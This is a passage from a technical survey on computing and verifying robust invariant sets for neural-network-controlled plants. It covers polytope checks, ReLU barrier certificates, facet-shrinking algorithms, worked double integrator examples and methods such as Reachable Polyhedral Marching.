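| x₂ = 1 | −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0 | −2x₁ − 3 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 | −2(x₁ + x₂) | −2 | −4/3 |

No maximum is positive, so the hexagon is invariant.

To reuse the embedding system, Harapanahalli and Coogan use what they call lifting, which describes the state with three numbers, y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁ + x₂. The hexagon becomes the part of the cube [−1, 1]³ that lies on the plane y₃ = y₁ + y₂, and real states never leave that plane. The sign condition now applies to the six faces of the cube.

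Each face includes points off the plane. These points correspond to no real state but could make the check fail, so the method first uses the plane's equation to narrow the ranges. On the face y₁ = 1, the equation becomes y₂ = y₃ − 1, which shrinks the range of y₂ from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0] and that of y₃ to [0, 1]. Without this step, the paper's formula would bound the outward velocity on this face by 2/3 instead of 0, and the check would fail.

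The bound of −4/3 is looser than the exact −2 because of how the method recovers x from y. Many formulas are possible, since x₁ equals both y₁ and y₃ − y₂. The example uses the least-squares formula, which turns −2(x₁ + x₂) into −(2/3)(y₁ + y₂ + 2y₃). On the facet y₃ = 1, interval arithmetic sets both y₁ and y₂ to 0, even though they must sum to 1. If the method instead uses x₁ = y₃ − y₂ and x₂ = y₂, the expression becomes −2y₃, and the bound is exactly −2. This choice also gives the exact value on the other two facets.

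In general, y = Hx for a matrix H, and any matrix H⁺ with H⁺H = I recovers x from y. All choices of H⁺ lead to valid proofs, but some give much tighter bounds. Harapanahalli and Coogan describe all choices of H⁺ with a matrix η of free parameters, which a computer can adjust.

### Training the controller to fit the polytope

The sign condition can also be used as a training objective, because its bounds are differentiable almost everywhere. Harapanahalli and Coogan fix the polytope in advance and, for each facet, add the penalty ReLU(r + ε) to the network's usual training loss, where r is the upper bound on the outward velocity and ε is a small margin. The penalty is zero when r guarantees that the state moves inwards at a rate of at least ε everywhere on the facet. Training adjusts the network and η together and stops when the sign condition holds, so the finished controller is already verified.

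Harapanahalli and Coogan tested this on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances upright, with three state variables and 2 per cent uncertainty in each of 11 physical parameters. Preparing the code took 139 seconds, and training took another 11. FI-ODE, an earlier method that trains a network first and then certifies a set by sampling its boundary, took 2,758 seconds. Its set was about 100 times as large as the polytope, with a volume of 0.158 compared with 0.00152. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set is larger because FI-ODE shapes it during training, while their polytope stays fixed.

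A second test used a platoon of vehicles that share one network. Each vehicle has a hexagon like the one in the table, scaled to different sizes along the platoon. Disturbances change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10 per cent.

| Vehicles | State variables | Lifted variables | Preparation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

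The method handles 56 state variables because it evaluates each facet once instead of splitting the state space, and the number of facets grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. The problem was also easier because the vehicles have simple dynamics and invariance was the only training goal. A controller that also has to follow a route or save fuel may be harder to train.

Training changes the controller, so it is not an option when engineers have to verify a given one. They can still adjust η or try other facet directions. If the network itself pushes the state out of the polytope, neither adjusting η nor tightening the bounds will help.

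### When a network describes the set

A neural network can also describe the candidate set. A barrier certificate is a function h for which {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is a safe invariant set that contains X₀. If h is smooth and its gradient is not zero on the boundary, Nagumo's condition requires that h not be falling at any state where h(x) = 0. But if h is a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, where h has no gradient. Some earlier methods assigned a slope to the ReLU at its kink, but Ren and colleagues point out that this does not justify using a theorem about smooth functions.

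A check at an inward corner can pass even though the state can leave the set from a nearby boundary point. For example, let h(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The set where h(x) ≥ 0 contains every state with at least one coordinate that is zero or more, so its boundary has an inward corner at the origin. Suppose the velocity is (1, −1) at the origin and nearby. From the origin, the state moves to points such as (0.1, −0.1), which are still in the set. But from the boundary point (−0.2, 0), it moves to (−0.1, −0.1), which is outside.

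Ren and colleagues prove that the set is invariant exactly when each flat piece passes its own test, including at its edges. If h(x) = w · x + c on a piece, the test is that w · v(x) must be at least 0 everywhere on that piece. At a corner, the velocity must pass the tests for all the pieces that meet there. In the example, both components would have to be at least 0 at the origin, so (1, −1) fails. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the boundary and positive everywhere inside, which rules out flat areas where h is zero.

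This also saves work, because an earlier exact method had to examine every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. The new algorithm finds one piece of the boundary by repeatedly halving a line between a state with positive h and one with negative h. If the boundary is connected, it then finds all the other pieces by moving across shared edges. For linear plants, a linear program determines whether each piece passes the test. For non-linear plants, the algorithm first searches for a state that fails the test, and if it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

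On four systems with two to six state variables, the algorithm verified 17 certificates and refuted the other seven. The earlier method verified only five, all for the system with two variables. Run times rose steeply with the number of state variables. A certificate with 32 neurons in one layer took 4 seconds for two variables, while one with 24 neurons in two layers took almost nine hours for six variables. In these problems, the network describes the set, and the plant can be any system ẋ = v(x). A ReLU controller inside v would divide the pieces further.

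Smooth networks have no corners, but their curved boundaries are hard to describe exactly. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) instead check throughout the set that some permitted input keeps the rate of change of h at or above −h. This condition allows h to fall inside the set, but on the boundary, where h is zero, it becomes Nagumo's condition. They divide the state space into triangles or their counterparts in other dimensions, as OvertPoly does, and use linear bounds on h and its gradient. For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for dReal. The largest computation examined three million regions in 36 minutes. These proofs establish control invariance, meaning that permitted inputs exist that keep the system in the set, but they don't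 show that a given controller chooses such inputs.

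## Choosing and shrinking polyhedral candidates

All the checks so far need a candidate set. Song and colleagues point out that the parallelotope check of Harapanahalli and colleagues does not specify which candidate to try next when one fails. One way to search is to fix the directions of the facets and let an algorithm adjust the offsets. A polyhedron with m facets in n dimensions has m(n + 1) unknowns if both directions and offsets are free, but only m if the directions are fixed. *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* (2013) fixes the directions to reduce the number of unknowns. Bad directions cannot lead to a false proof, because the final set still has to pass the one-step check, but there may be no invariant set with those directions.

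### Choosing the directions

Using the coordinate axes as facet directions requires the fewest decisions and gives a box with 2n facets in n dimensions, but many systems have no invariant box. Facets that bound the difference between two variables help when safety depends on a gap, as in cruise control. Octagons add diagonal facets, but how much these help depends on the variables' units. If one variable ranges over thousands and the other over tenths, a diagonal facet cuts off little that the box doesn't already exclude. For this reason, *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* rescales one variable in a nuclear reactor example by a factor of five before using octagons, which reduces the number of facets needed.

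The linearized loop often gives better directions. Suppose the loop near its equilibrium is approximately x⁺ = Mx. A left eigenvector of M is a row h with hM = λh, so each step multiplies h · x by λ, regardless of the rest of the state. If λ lies between −1 and 1, the strip |h · x| ≤ b is invariant for any offset b. The strips from n independent eigenvectors of this kind intersect in a parallelotope, which is also invariant for the linearized loop. The actual loop includes the network's nonlinearity and the disturbances, so the parallelotope is only a candidate invariant set for it.

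In continuous time, the eigenvalues have to be negative instead. Harapanahalli and Coogan illustrate this with u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the controller from their hexagon example. It makes 2x₁ + x₂ decay at rate 1 and x₁ + x₂ at rate 2, so the parallelogram where both lie within ±1/2 is invariant. They chose the directions for their Segway the same way, using the linear controller that the network learns to imitate. If an eigenvalue is complex, the state rotates, so no single real direction shrinks on its own and the set needs more sides.

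If a linear or predictive controller already has an invariant polytope, the candidate for a network that imitates the controller can reuse that polytope's facets, as Karg and Lucia did for their polygon.

Simulated trajectories can also supply directions. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the simulated states vary most, and these define a tilted box. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, warn that such boxes can still be too loose, and derive directions from the network's weights instead. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the rows of C are the facet directions of the input set, they use the rows of CW† for the output set, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W. When W is invertible, W† is the ordinary inverse, and the rows of CW† are exactly the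 facet directions of the image of the input set under W.

Entesari and Fazlyab use these directions for reach sets, so the directions can change at every step, but an invariant set has to keep the same facets before and after the step. Engineers could take the directions from a late step of the analysis and hold them fixed, but the match would only be approximate.

### The shrinking algorithm

Once the directions h₁ to h_m are fixed, the search can start with the largest polyhedron that these directions allow inside the safe region. If states leave through a facet, the algorithm moves that facet inward and checks again.

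```
choose offsets b so that S = {x : h_i · x ≤ b_i for all i} is safe
choose a margin ε > 0

repeat:
    if S is empty or does not contain X₀:
        stop with "no set found"
    for each facet i:
        M_i = upper bound on h_i · F(x) over all x in S,
              plus d_i for the disturbance
    if M_i ≤ b_i for every facet i:
        stop with "S is invariant"
    for each facet i with M_i > b_i:
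        b_i = b_i − (M_i − b_i) − ε
```

The bounds M_i can come from a MILP or from bound propagation. Looser bounds make the algorithm remove more states than necessary, but any set it returns is still invariant. That set is also safe, because the algorithm starts from a safe set and only removes states.

*Computation of Polytopic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming* (2010) uses a similar loop for continuous-time plants with polynomial dynamics. It fixes the directions, checks each facet with a linear program, and moves facets when the check fails. The main change when a neural network controls the plant is that each check becomes one of the harder maximizations described earlier.

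### Five rounds on a double integrator

The following example is a hand calculation, not a published result. A double integrator is a mass with position p and velocity v whose input u changes the velocity:

p⁺ = p + v and v⁺ = v + u.

The controller is the two-neuron network from the running example, applied to z = 0.125p + 0.75v instead of x. It outputs −z, limited to [−1, 1]. The position must stay within ±18 and the velocity within ±6, and there are no disturbances.

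A box fails here because the next position is p + v, which can exceed the position limit by as much as 6. Even with no margin, the algorithm lowers that limit from 18 to 12, then to 6, then to 0, and then the box is empty. Each time, the corner with the largest position and velocity leaves through the same facet.

The linearized loop suggests better directions. While z is between −1 and 1, p + 2v shrinks to three quarters of its value at each step, and p + 4v shrinks to half. Let a be the limit on |p + 2v| and c the limit on |p + 4v|. The starting set with a = c = 6 just fits inside the safe region, with corners at (18, −6), (6, 0), (−18, 6) and (−6, 0).

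When z exceeds 1, the network pushes back less than the linear rule would. The shortfall z − 1 adds 2(z − 1) to the next value of p + 2v and 4(z − 1) to that of p + 4v. For the sets in this run, the largest next values are

- 0.75a for p + 2v, so this facet always passes;
- 1.5c + 0.5a − 4 for p + 4v, at the corner where p + 4v = c and p + 2v = −a.

In the first round, that corner is (−18, 6). There z = 2.25, so u = −1 and the next state is (−12, 5). At that state p + 4v = 8, which exceeds the limit of 6. The algorithm uses a margin of 0.2. By symmetry, the opposite facet moves in the same way, and a stays at 6.

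| Round | Limit c | Largest next p + 4v | Violation | Inward move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.225 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 1.8125 | none | none |

The set |p + 2v| ≤ 6, |p + 4v| ≤ 1.875 is therefore invariant. Its area is 22.5, compared with 72 for the starting set. Limits of 4 on both quantities also give an invariant set, with a larger area of 32. The algorithm did not find that set because it never moved the facets for p + 2v.

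### Why one move is not enough

Moving a facet inward by the size of the violation may not be enough, because states must then stay within a smaller set. In the second round, the state (−15.8, 4.9) moves to a state with p + 4v = 4.7, which was inside the set when the limit was 6 but is outside now that the limit is 3.8. This can happen to states anywhere in the set, including those next to a facet that has not moved.

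If the maxima are exact, a facet that passes and doesn't move will keep passing as the polytope shrinks, because its maximum is taken over fewer states. But *Controller Synthesis for Robust Invariance of Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming* (2011) notes that moving some facets may leave others no longer touching the polytope, and pulls those inward until they touch it again. This lowers their limits, so a facet that passed before can now fail.

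Without the margin, the algorithm never finishes on this example. The limit c goes from 6 to 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and each move halves its distance from 2. The set with c = 2 would pass, but the algorithm only approaches it. With the margin, every move is larger than 0.2, so c can move at most 30 times before the set is empty. The algorithm therefore has to stop, though it may not have found an invariant set.

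A minimum step has the same effect. The facet then moves by the violation or by a fixed amount, whichever is larger. In the original running example with one state variable, shrinking from [−5, 5] without a minimum step brings the ends ever closer to ±4.5. With a minimum step of 0.05, the set shrinks to [−4.4548, 4.4548] after nine moves and passes. Larger steps need fewer rounds but may skip a narrow range of offsets that would have worked.

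### When the wrong facet moves

When states leave through one facet, sometimes a different facet should move. Suppose the double integrator search starts from a = 4 and c = 12, in a safe region large enough to allow this. With no margin, the limits become 2 and 8, then 1 and 7, then 0 and 7, and then the set is empty. Yet the set with a = c = 4 lies inside the starting set and is invariant.

States leave through the facet for p + 2v here because p + 4v is too large. At the worst corner, the next value of p + 2v is 0.5a + 0.5c − 2, which exceeds the bound a by 0.5c − 0.5a − 2. Lowering a by 1 increases this violation by 0.5, while lowering c by 1 reduces it by 0.5. Lowering c alone from 12 to 4 removes the violations at both facets.

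*Computation of Polytopic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming* addresses this problem with sensitivity analysis, which estimates how each facet's result would change if any facet moved. A linear programming solver computes these rates of change along with the optimum. For a network, the rates hold only while the same neurons stay active at the worst state, so each move should be small enough to keep the estimate useful.

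Uniform scaling avoids choosing a facet, but a smaller copy of an invariant set may not be invariant. In the one-variable running example, [−4, 4] is invariant but [−0.1, 0.1] is not, because the disturbance alone can move the state by 0.1 and the smaller interval's image is [−0.12, 0.12]. Even without disturbances, a system controlled by a trained network may settle slightly away from its target. The leader vehicle of Harapanahalli and colleagues settles at a position of about 0.01 instead of 0. A box around the origin that is too small to contain that point is not invariant, because trajectories leave the box on their way there.

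### Shrinking a set that is already invariant

Once the check passes, we can shrink the set without losing invariance. Suppose S is convex and F(S) ⊆ S. Let S′ be the convex hull of F(S), the smallest convex set that contains the image. Because S is convex, S′ ⊆ S. Therefore F(S′) ⊆ F(S) ⊆ S′, so S′ is also invariant.

The same argument works for template polyhedra without computing a hull. The algorithm replaces each offset b_i with the bound M_i from the successful check, or with any value between M_i and b_i, chosen separately for each facet. F(S) still satisfies the new limits, and the new set lies inside S. This holds even if the bounds are loose, as long as they are valid.

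In the double integrator example, the successful check gives the bounds 4.5 and 1.8125, which define another invariant set. Repeating the calculation gives 3.375 and about 0.97. Each set contains the next, as in the nested family that Harapanahalli and colleagues compute in continuous time. A state that starts in the first set is in the second after one step and in the third after two. But the smaller sets cover fewer starting states, so a proof that requires the invariant set to contain X₀ should keep the larger set.

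### Other recent searches

Several recent methods for neural network loops do not move the facets of a fixed template. Song and colleagues keep a box and learn new coordinates in which it is invariant. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) starts from a region of attraction found by a linear analysis and tries to enlarge it. It solves a sequence of semidefinite programs (convex problems with matrix constraints), each certifying a region at least as large as the last. Polynomial inequalities describe these regions, so their boundaries can be curved.

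*Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) studies how to build a ReLU network that serves as a Lyapunov function V for a given piecewise-linear loop. Because V has flat pieces, the invariant sets V(x) ≤ ρ that it can certify have flat facets, whose directions come from the network's weights.

Other work searches for control-invariant sets, where the control input can be chosen freely. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, use unions of boxes to approximate the largest such set from inside and outside, for systems in which a neural network corrects the plant model. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) divides the state space into a grid and uses optimization with integer variables. A set from either method could serve as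 a starting candidate for a given controller, but it would still need to pass the one-step check with that controller.

### Using the set of a known controller

If a network imitates a controller with a known polyhedral invariant set, a bound on the imitation error can replace the search for a set. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) does this for uncertain linear plants, whose matrices can be any weighted average of several known ones, with weights that can change at every step. As with predictive controllers, the network is a faster replacement for the original controller.

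They start from a control-invariant set S = {x : Hx ≤ 1}, whose facets all have offset 1. Let Ψ(x) be the largest entry of Hx, which is the factor by which S must be scaled for its boundary to pass through x. The original controller guarantees Ψ(x⁺) ≤ λΨ(x), with a contraction factor λ below 1, so each step moves the state into a smaller copy of S.

Suppose the network's output differs from the original controller's by at most ē anywhere in S. The difference changes the next state, and so raises Ψ by at most τē, where the constant τ depends on the facets and on how strongly the input affects the plant. The network therefore guarantees

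Ψ(x⁺) ≤ λΨ(x) + τē.

S is invariant under the network if λ + τē ≤ 1, because the original controller's contraction leaves a margin of 1 − λ for the network's error. For a copy of S scaled by β, the condition becomes βλ + τē ≤ β, or β ≥ τē/(1 − λ). Smaller copies may not be invariant, because the margin shrinks with the set while the permitted error stays the same.

In one of their examples, S has 30 facets, λ is 0.95, and the network's largest error is 0.0064. The published threshold implies that τ is about 0.6. If the state starts on the boundary of S, Ψ is at most about 0.954 after one step, so S is invariant. The trajectory then approaches a copy of S shrunk to about 7.7 per cent of its side length.

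Fabiani and Goulart compute ē with a MILP that contains both the network and the original controller. They first prove that this optimization-based controller is piecewise linear, so the MILP can encode it exactly. All ten of their test cases passed, but these were small, with two state variables, one input and networks with two hidden layers of two to four neurons each. The MILP took about 76 to 82 seconds for sets with six or eight facets and over 160 seconds for the set with 30, because every facet adds constraints and binary variables.

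This method has to allow for the worst error in the worst direction at every state, so a network can fail the test because of a large error where it does no harm, such as near the centre of S. A direct one-step check would accept such a network and would not have to encode the original controller, but it would need a separate maximization for each combination of a facet and a known pair of plant matrices. The error bound takes a single MILP and also proves how fast trajectories approach the smaller set.

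### Learning the set as a classifier

Lechner and colleagues also learn a candidate set by training a ReLU network g to separate states inside the set from states outside. The candidate is all states with g(x) ≥ 0. Its boundary consists of flat pieces, but training determines their directions and positions, so the set need not be convex. They developed the method for the controllers with random weights described earlier, which become ordinary networks when the permitted interval around each mean weight has zero width.

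A learner alternates with a verifier, starting by training g on sampled initial states labelled "inside" and sampled unsafe states labelled "outside". The verifier then uses a MILP to check each of the three conditions for a safe invariant set. If a condition fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the learner uses to retrain g. If the counterexample is an initial or unsafe state, its correct label is known. If the one-step check fails, the counterexample is a state x in the candidate whose successor x′ is outside it, and the learner could either exclude x or include x′. The training loss multiplies the classification errors of these two corrections, so it falls to zero if either one succeeds. The candidate can therefore grow as well as shrink, unlike a set in the shrinking algorithm.

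The learner can also label random states by simulating from them and recording whether the trajectory becomes unsafe. Lechner and colleagues call this bootstrapping. Some labels may be wrong, because a trajectory can become unsafe after the simulation ends, but the labels only guide training and the verifier still checks the result.

The experiments covered an unstable linear plant, a pendulum with piecewise-linear equations, and an aircraft-like agent that avoids an intruder. For each, one controller had random weights in all layers and another had them only from the second layer on. The table shows the largest interval around the mean weights for which the method proved safety, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the weights.

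| Problem | Layers with random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant | From the second | None | 1.5σ, 569 s | 2σ, 760 s |
| Linear plant | All | 0.2σ, 3 s | 0.5σ, 6 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| Pendulum | From the second | None | 2σ, 220 s | 2σ, 40 s |
| Pendulum | All | None | 0.2σ, 1,729 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | From the second | None | None | 2σ, 154 s |
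| Collision avoidance | All | None | None | 1.5σ, 225 s |

The first guess was almost never invariant, so counterexamples were essential. For collision avoidance, counterexamples were not enough without the simulated labels. This is probably because the initial states are far from the intruder and the unsafe states are collisions, so neither set gives the learner labels for the states in between, where the boundary has to lie.

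These problems have only two or three state variables, and the one-step check needs two copies of g and one of the controller in the same MILP. Retraining may also continue forever, since fixing one counterexample can create another. The published algorithm returns "unsafe" when time runs out, but this means only that it found no certificate. Lechner and colleagues do not give a method for proving that a controller is unsafe, and leave that to future work.

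## The largest and smallest invariant sets

A successful search returns one invariant set, which may be much smaller than the largest one possible. In the double integrator example, the shrinking algorithm found a set with an area of 22.5 and missed one with an area of 32. Engineers can judge such a result by comparing it with the largest invariant set inside the safe region. This largest set contains every state from which the loop can safely start. The smallest invariant set shows how closely the controller can hold the state to its target despite persistent disturbances.

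### Both sets for the running example

The maximal robust positively invariant set is the union of all invariant sets inside the safe region. This union is invariant because any state in it belongs to one of those sets, and its successors stay there. The maximal set contains exactly the states from which the loop stays safe for unlimited time under every permitted disturbance. If X₀ contains even one state outside it, some sequence of disturbances makes the loop unsafe from that state, so no invariant set inside the safe region contains all of X₀.

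The minimal robust positively invariant set is the non-empty closed invariant set that lies inside all the others. Some loops have no such set. For example, if a loop without disturbances has two stable equilibria, each equilibrium is an invariant set, and no non-empty set lies inside both.

For the running example, suppose that states beyond ±6 are unsafe. An interval [−r, r] is invariant exactly when g(r) + 0.1 ≤ r.

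- For r up to 1, this means 0.2r + 0.1 ≤ r, so r ≥ 0.125.
- For r above 1, it means 1.2r − 0.9 ≤ r, so r ≤ 4.5.

The interval is therefore invariant exactly when 0.125 ≤ r ≤ 4.5, and the two limits give the minimal and maximal sets. No safe invariant set can contain a state above 4.5, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 would push that state further and further from zero. A closed safe invariant set must contain all of [−0.125, 0.125], because the state settles at 1.25w under a constant disturbance w, and these resting points fill the interval.

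Stronger disturbances bring the two sets closer together. If w can be as large as w̄ in either direction, r must lie between 1.25w̄ and 5(1 − w̄). For w̄ = 0.4, the range is 0.5 to 3. At w̄ = 0.8 both limits equal 1, and for larger w̄ the loop has no bounded invariant set.

### Working backwards from the safe region

The standard way to compute the maximal set uses predecessors. Let Pre(S) be the set of all states whose successors lie in S under every permitted disturbance. S is invariant exactly when S ⊆ Pre(S). The iteration starts with the safe region S₀ and repeats

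S_{k+1} = S_k ∩ Pre(S_k).

S_k contains exactly the states from which the loop stays safe for k steps, so it contains the maximal set. If a round removes no states, S_k is invariant and equals the maximal set.

For the rotating loop and the box [−1, 1]², this takes one round and gives the same octagon that k-induction produced earlier. It covers 91 per cent of the box's area, compared with 83 per cent for the largest regular octagon. For a linear loop x⁺ = Mx, each round takes a facet h · x ≤ b and adds the facet (hM) · x ≤ b unless it is redundant. If the loop is stable and its minimal set lies strictly inside a bounded safe region, the iteration always ends, but the polytope may have many more facets than a hand-picked one.

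In the running example, the iteration never ends, like the shrinking algorithm without a margin. The half-width follows r⁺ = (r + 0.9)/1.2, so it falls from 6 to 5.75, 5.54 and 5.37, and each round removes a sixth of the remaining distance to 4.5. Each interval is an outer bound on the maximal set, but none is invariant. After 28 rounds the half-width is 4.509, and a trajectory starting at an endpoint can still become unsafe.

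The outer bounds can prove that a starting state is dangerous. The state 5.4 lies outside S₃, so some sequence of disturbances must drive the system from there to an unsafe state within three steps. With w = 0.1 at every step, the state moves to 5.58, 5.80 and then 6.06.

To obtain an invariant set, engineers can add a tolerance ε. Each round then keeps only the states whose successors lie at least ε inside S_k. The iteration stops once S_{k+1} still contains every state that was at least ε inside S_k. S_{k+1} is then invariant, because all its successors are among those states. With ε = 0.02, the iteration stops after 16 rounds with a half-width of about 4.487. If the safe region is bounded, the iteration always stops eventually, though the set may be empty by then. Each round before that removes a state that was at least ε inside the set, and such states from different rounds are at least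 ε apart, so a bounded region can hold only finitely many of them.

### Growing a set from the inside

Another way to avoid the problem is to start with a small invariant set and work backwards. If S is invariant, then Pre(S) contains S, and every successor of a state in Pre(S) lies in S and so in Pre(S). The part of Pre(S) inside the safe region is therefore also invariant. Starting from [−1, 1], the running example gives sets with half-widths of 1.58, 2.07 and 2.47 after the first three rounds, and 4.479 after 28. Engineers can stop after any round and still have an invariant set.

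This method finds only states from which the loop reaches the starting set. If the loop can also stay safe elsewhere, for example near another equilibrium, the grown set misses those states however long the computation runs.

### Working forwards to the minimal set

The iteration for the minimal set starts at the equilibrium, T₀ = {0}, and repeatedly applies the closed-loop map, T_{k+1} = F(T_k). T_k contains every state that disturbances can produce within k steps. These sets grow because w = 0 is a permitted disturbance, so the state may stay at the equilibrium. They converge if some bounded invariant set contains the equilibrium, since every T_k then stays inside that set. For a linear loop x⁺ = Mx + w with bounded disturbances, they converge if all eigenvalues of M are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

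The table compares the half-widths from the three iterations in the running example.

| Round | Backwards from [−6, 6] | Backwards from [−1, 1] | Forwards from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.75 | 1.58 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.54 | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.47 | 0.124 |
| Limit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Invariant before the limit? | No | Yes | No |

The forward sets are slightly too small to be invariant, but for linear loops a simple enlargement corrects this. Let W be a convex set of disturbances that contains 0. After s steps from the equilibrium, the state can be anywhere in

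T_s = W + MW + … + M^{s−1}W,

where adding two sets means adding every element of one to every element of the other. Suppose that M^sW fits inside αW for some α below 1. Then T_s/(1 − α) is invariant. The next step multiplies this set by M and adds W, which produces one new term, M^sW/(1 − α). That term fits inside αW/(1 − α), and adding W gives W/(1 − α), which is the first term of the enlarged set. Near zero, the running example has M = 0.2, so s = 1 and α = 0.2 already give the exact half-width, 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. With more state variables the result is usually somewhat larger than the minimal set.

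### Why ReLU networks complicate the iteration

For a linear loop, the predecessor of a polyhedron is a polyhedron. With a ReLU network and a piecewise-linear plant, the loop follows its own rule C_jx + d_j in each polyhedral region P_j. Without disturbances, the predecessor of {x : Hx ≤ b} is then the union of the pieces

P_j ∩ {x : HC_jx ≤ b − Hd_j}.

Each piece is convex, but the union may not be. For example, two ReLU neurons can represent the loop x⁺ = 3 − 2|x|. Suppose states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The state 0 moves to 3, so the first round removes the states around 0 and leaves [−2, −0.5] and [0.5, 2]. The second round removes the states that lead into this gap, which leaves four intervals, and the third round leaves six.

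In the running example, the sets remain intervals because F is increasing. In general, the number of pieces that make up a set can grow with every round, and the algorithm has to compute the predecessor of each piece.

Disturbances add another difficulty, because different disturbances may send the same state to different pieces of the set. Testing each piece separately would wrongly reject such a state. An exact algorithm instead finds all combinations of state and disturbance that lead outside the set, and removes every state that occurs in one.

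### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) carries out these computations exactly by listing every linear piece of a ReLU network. RPM starts at one state and records which neurons are active there. Each neuron contributes one linear inequality that holds until the neuron switches, and together the inequalities describe the polyhedron around the state. RPM then solves linear programs to determine which inequalities form facets. At each facet, it switches the neurons that change there to get the activation pattern of the neighbouring polyhedron. It repeats this until it has visited every polyhedron in the region of interest.

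Most on/off combinations of neurons never occur, as in Karg and Lucia's example. Vincent and Schwager give Nⁿ as a better estimate than 2^N of the number of pieces for a network with N neurons and n inputs. One of their networks has 40 hidden neurons and two inputs but only 248 pieces.

This network is a learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard non-linear test system, run backwards in time so that trajectories near the origin converge. Vincent and Schwager use RPM to compute a region of attraction. They first look for an equilibrium by solving C_jx + d_j = x in each piece. If the solution lies inside its piece and all eigenvalues of C_j have magnitude below 1, the equilibrium is stable. They then use methods for linear systems to find a small invariant polyhedron around it, and use RPM to compute backwards from that polyhedron. For this deterministic model, every set RPM computes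 is invariant, and all trajectories that start in the set converge to the equilibrium. After 30 steps, the set approaches the oscillator's true region of attraction, which is not convex.

Vincent and Schwager also found a way to skip most of the pieces. If the closed-loop map is continuous and one-to-one with a continuous inverse, the preimage of a connected set is connected. RPM can then start inside the preimage and move only to neighbours of pieces that belong to it. A sufficient test for this property compares the signs of certain determinants across all pieces. The learned oscillator passed, although it was not trained to have the property. For ten steps at once, RPM visited 2,735 of 33,946 pieces and took one minute instead of 16.

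In their largest example, a given neural network controller steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway using camera images. The state is the aircraft's sideways position, within 5 metres of the centre line, and its heading, within 15 degrees. One network predicts the image from the state, another computes the rudder angle from the image, and a third predicts the next state. Together they form a single ReLU network with 93,298 pieces, which RPM took 44 hours to list.

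The closed loop has two stable equilibria and one unstable one, so where the aircraft settles depends on where it starts. Vincent and Schwager grew a region of attraction around each stable equilibrium for 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing. They limited the computation by using the one-to-one property again, working back one step at a time and merging polyhedra where possible. The two regions together consist of 13,805 polyhedra.

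These regions are exact for the three networks, but the analysis includes no disturbance to cover errors in the predicted images or states. The number of pieces is also a concern, since this system has only two state variables.

### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, like Fabiani and Goulart, bound how much a network's output can differ from that of the controller it imitates. They treat this difference as a disturbance on the plant's input. If the largest difference is within the range the original controller tolerates, that controller's guarantee also holds for the network.

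The original controller in their example is a tube-based predictive controller. It plans a trajectory for a plant without disturbances, and a linear feedback law K keeps the actual state close to the plan. For the plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the deviation e from the plan follows

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + Bw.

Let E be the minimal robust invariant set of this rule. If the deviation starts in E, it stays there, so the actual trajectory remains in a "tube" around the planned one. The plan must stay far enough from the constraints to leave room for E. A larger invariant set would also work, but it would restrict the plan more than necessary.

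Schwan and colleagues applied this to an electronic power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. Its input is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a switch is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of the predictive controller's decisions, then used a MILP to prove that the network's output never differs from the controller's by more than 0.073. The predictive controller tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1, so from any state where it can find a plan, the system under the network's control meets the state constraints for unlimited time and converges to the minimal robust invariant set around the target.

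The proof does not show convergence to the target itself, because the network's error may keep the state moving inside E. To guarantee convergence, Schwan and colleagues propose switching from the network to the linear law K once the state enters E.

The network's error bound of 0.073 also uses up most of the tolerance. Only 0.027 remains for the distortion caused by switching, which the input disturbance normally represents in a real converter. According to the paper, the network limits its output to between −1 and 1, although a duty cycle must lie between 0 and 1. Limiting the output to the correct range would not invalidate the error bound, because the predictive controller's output is already in that range.

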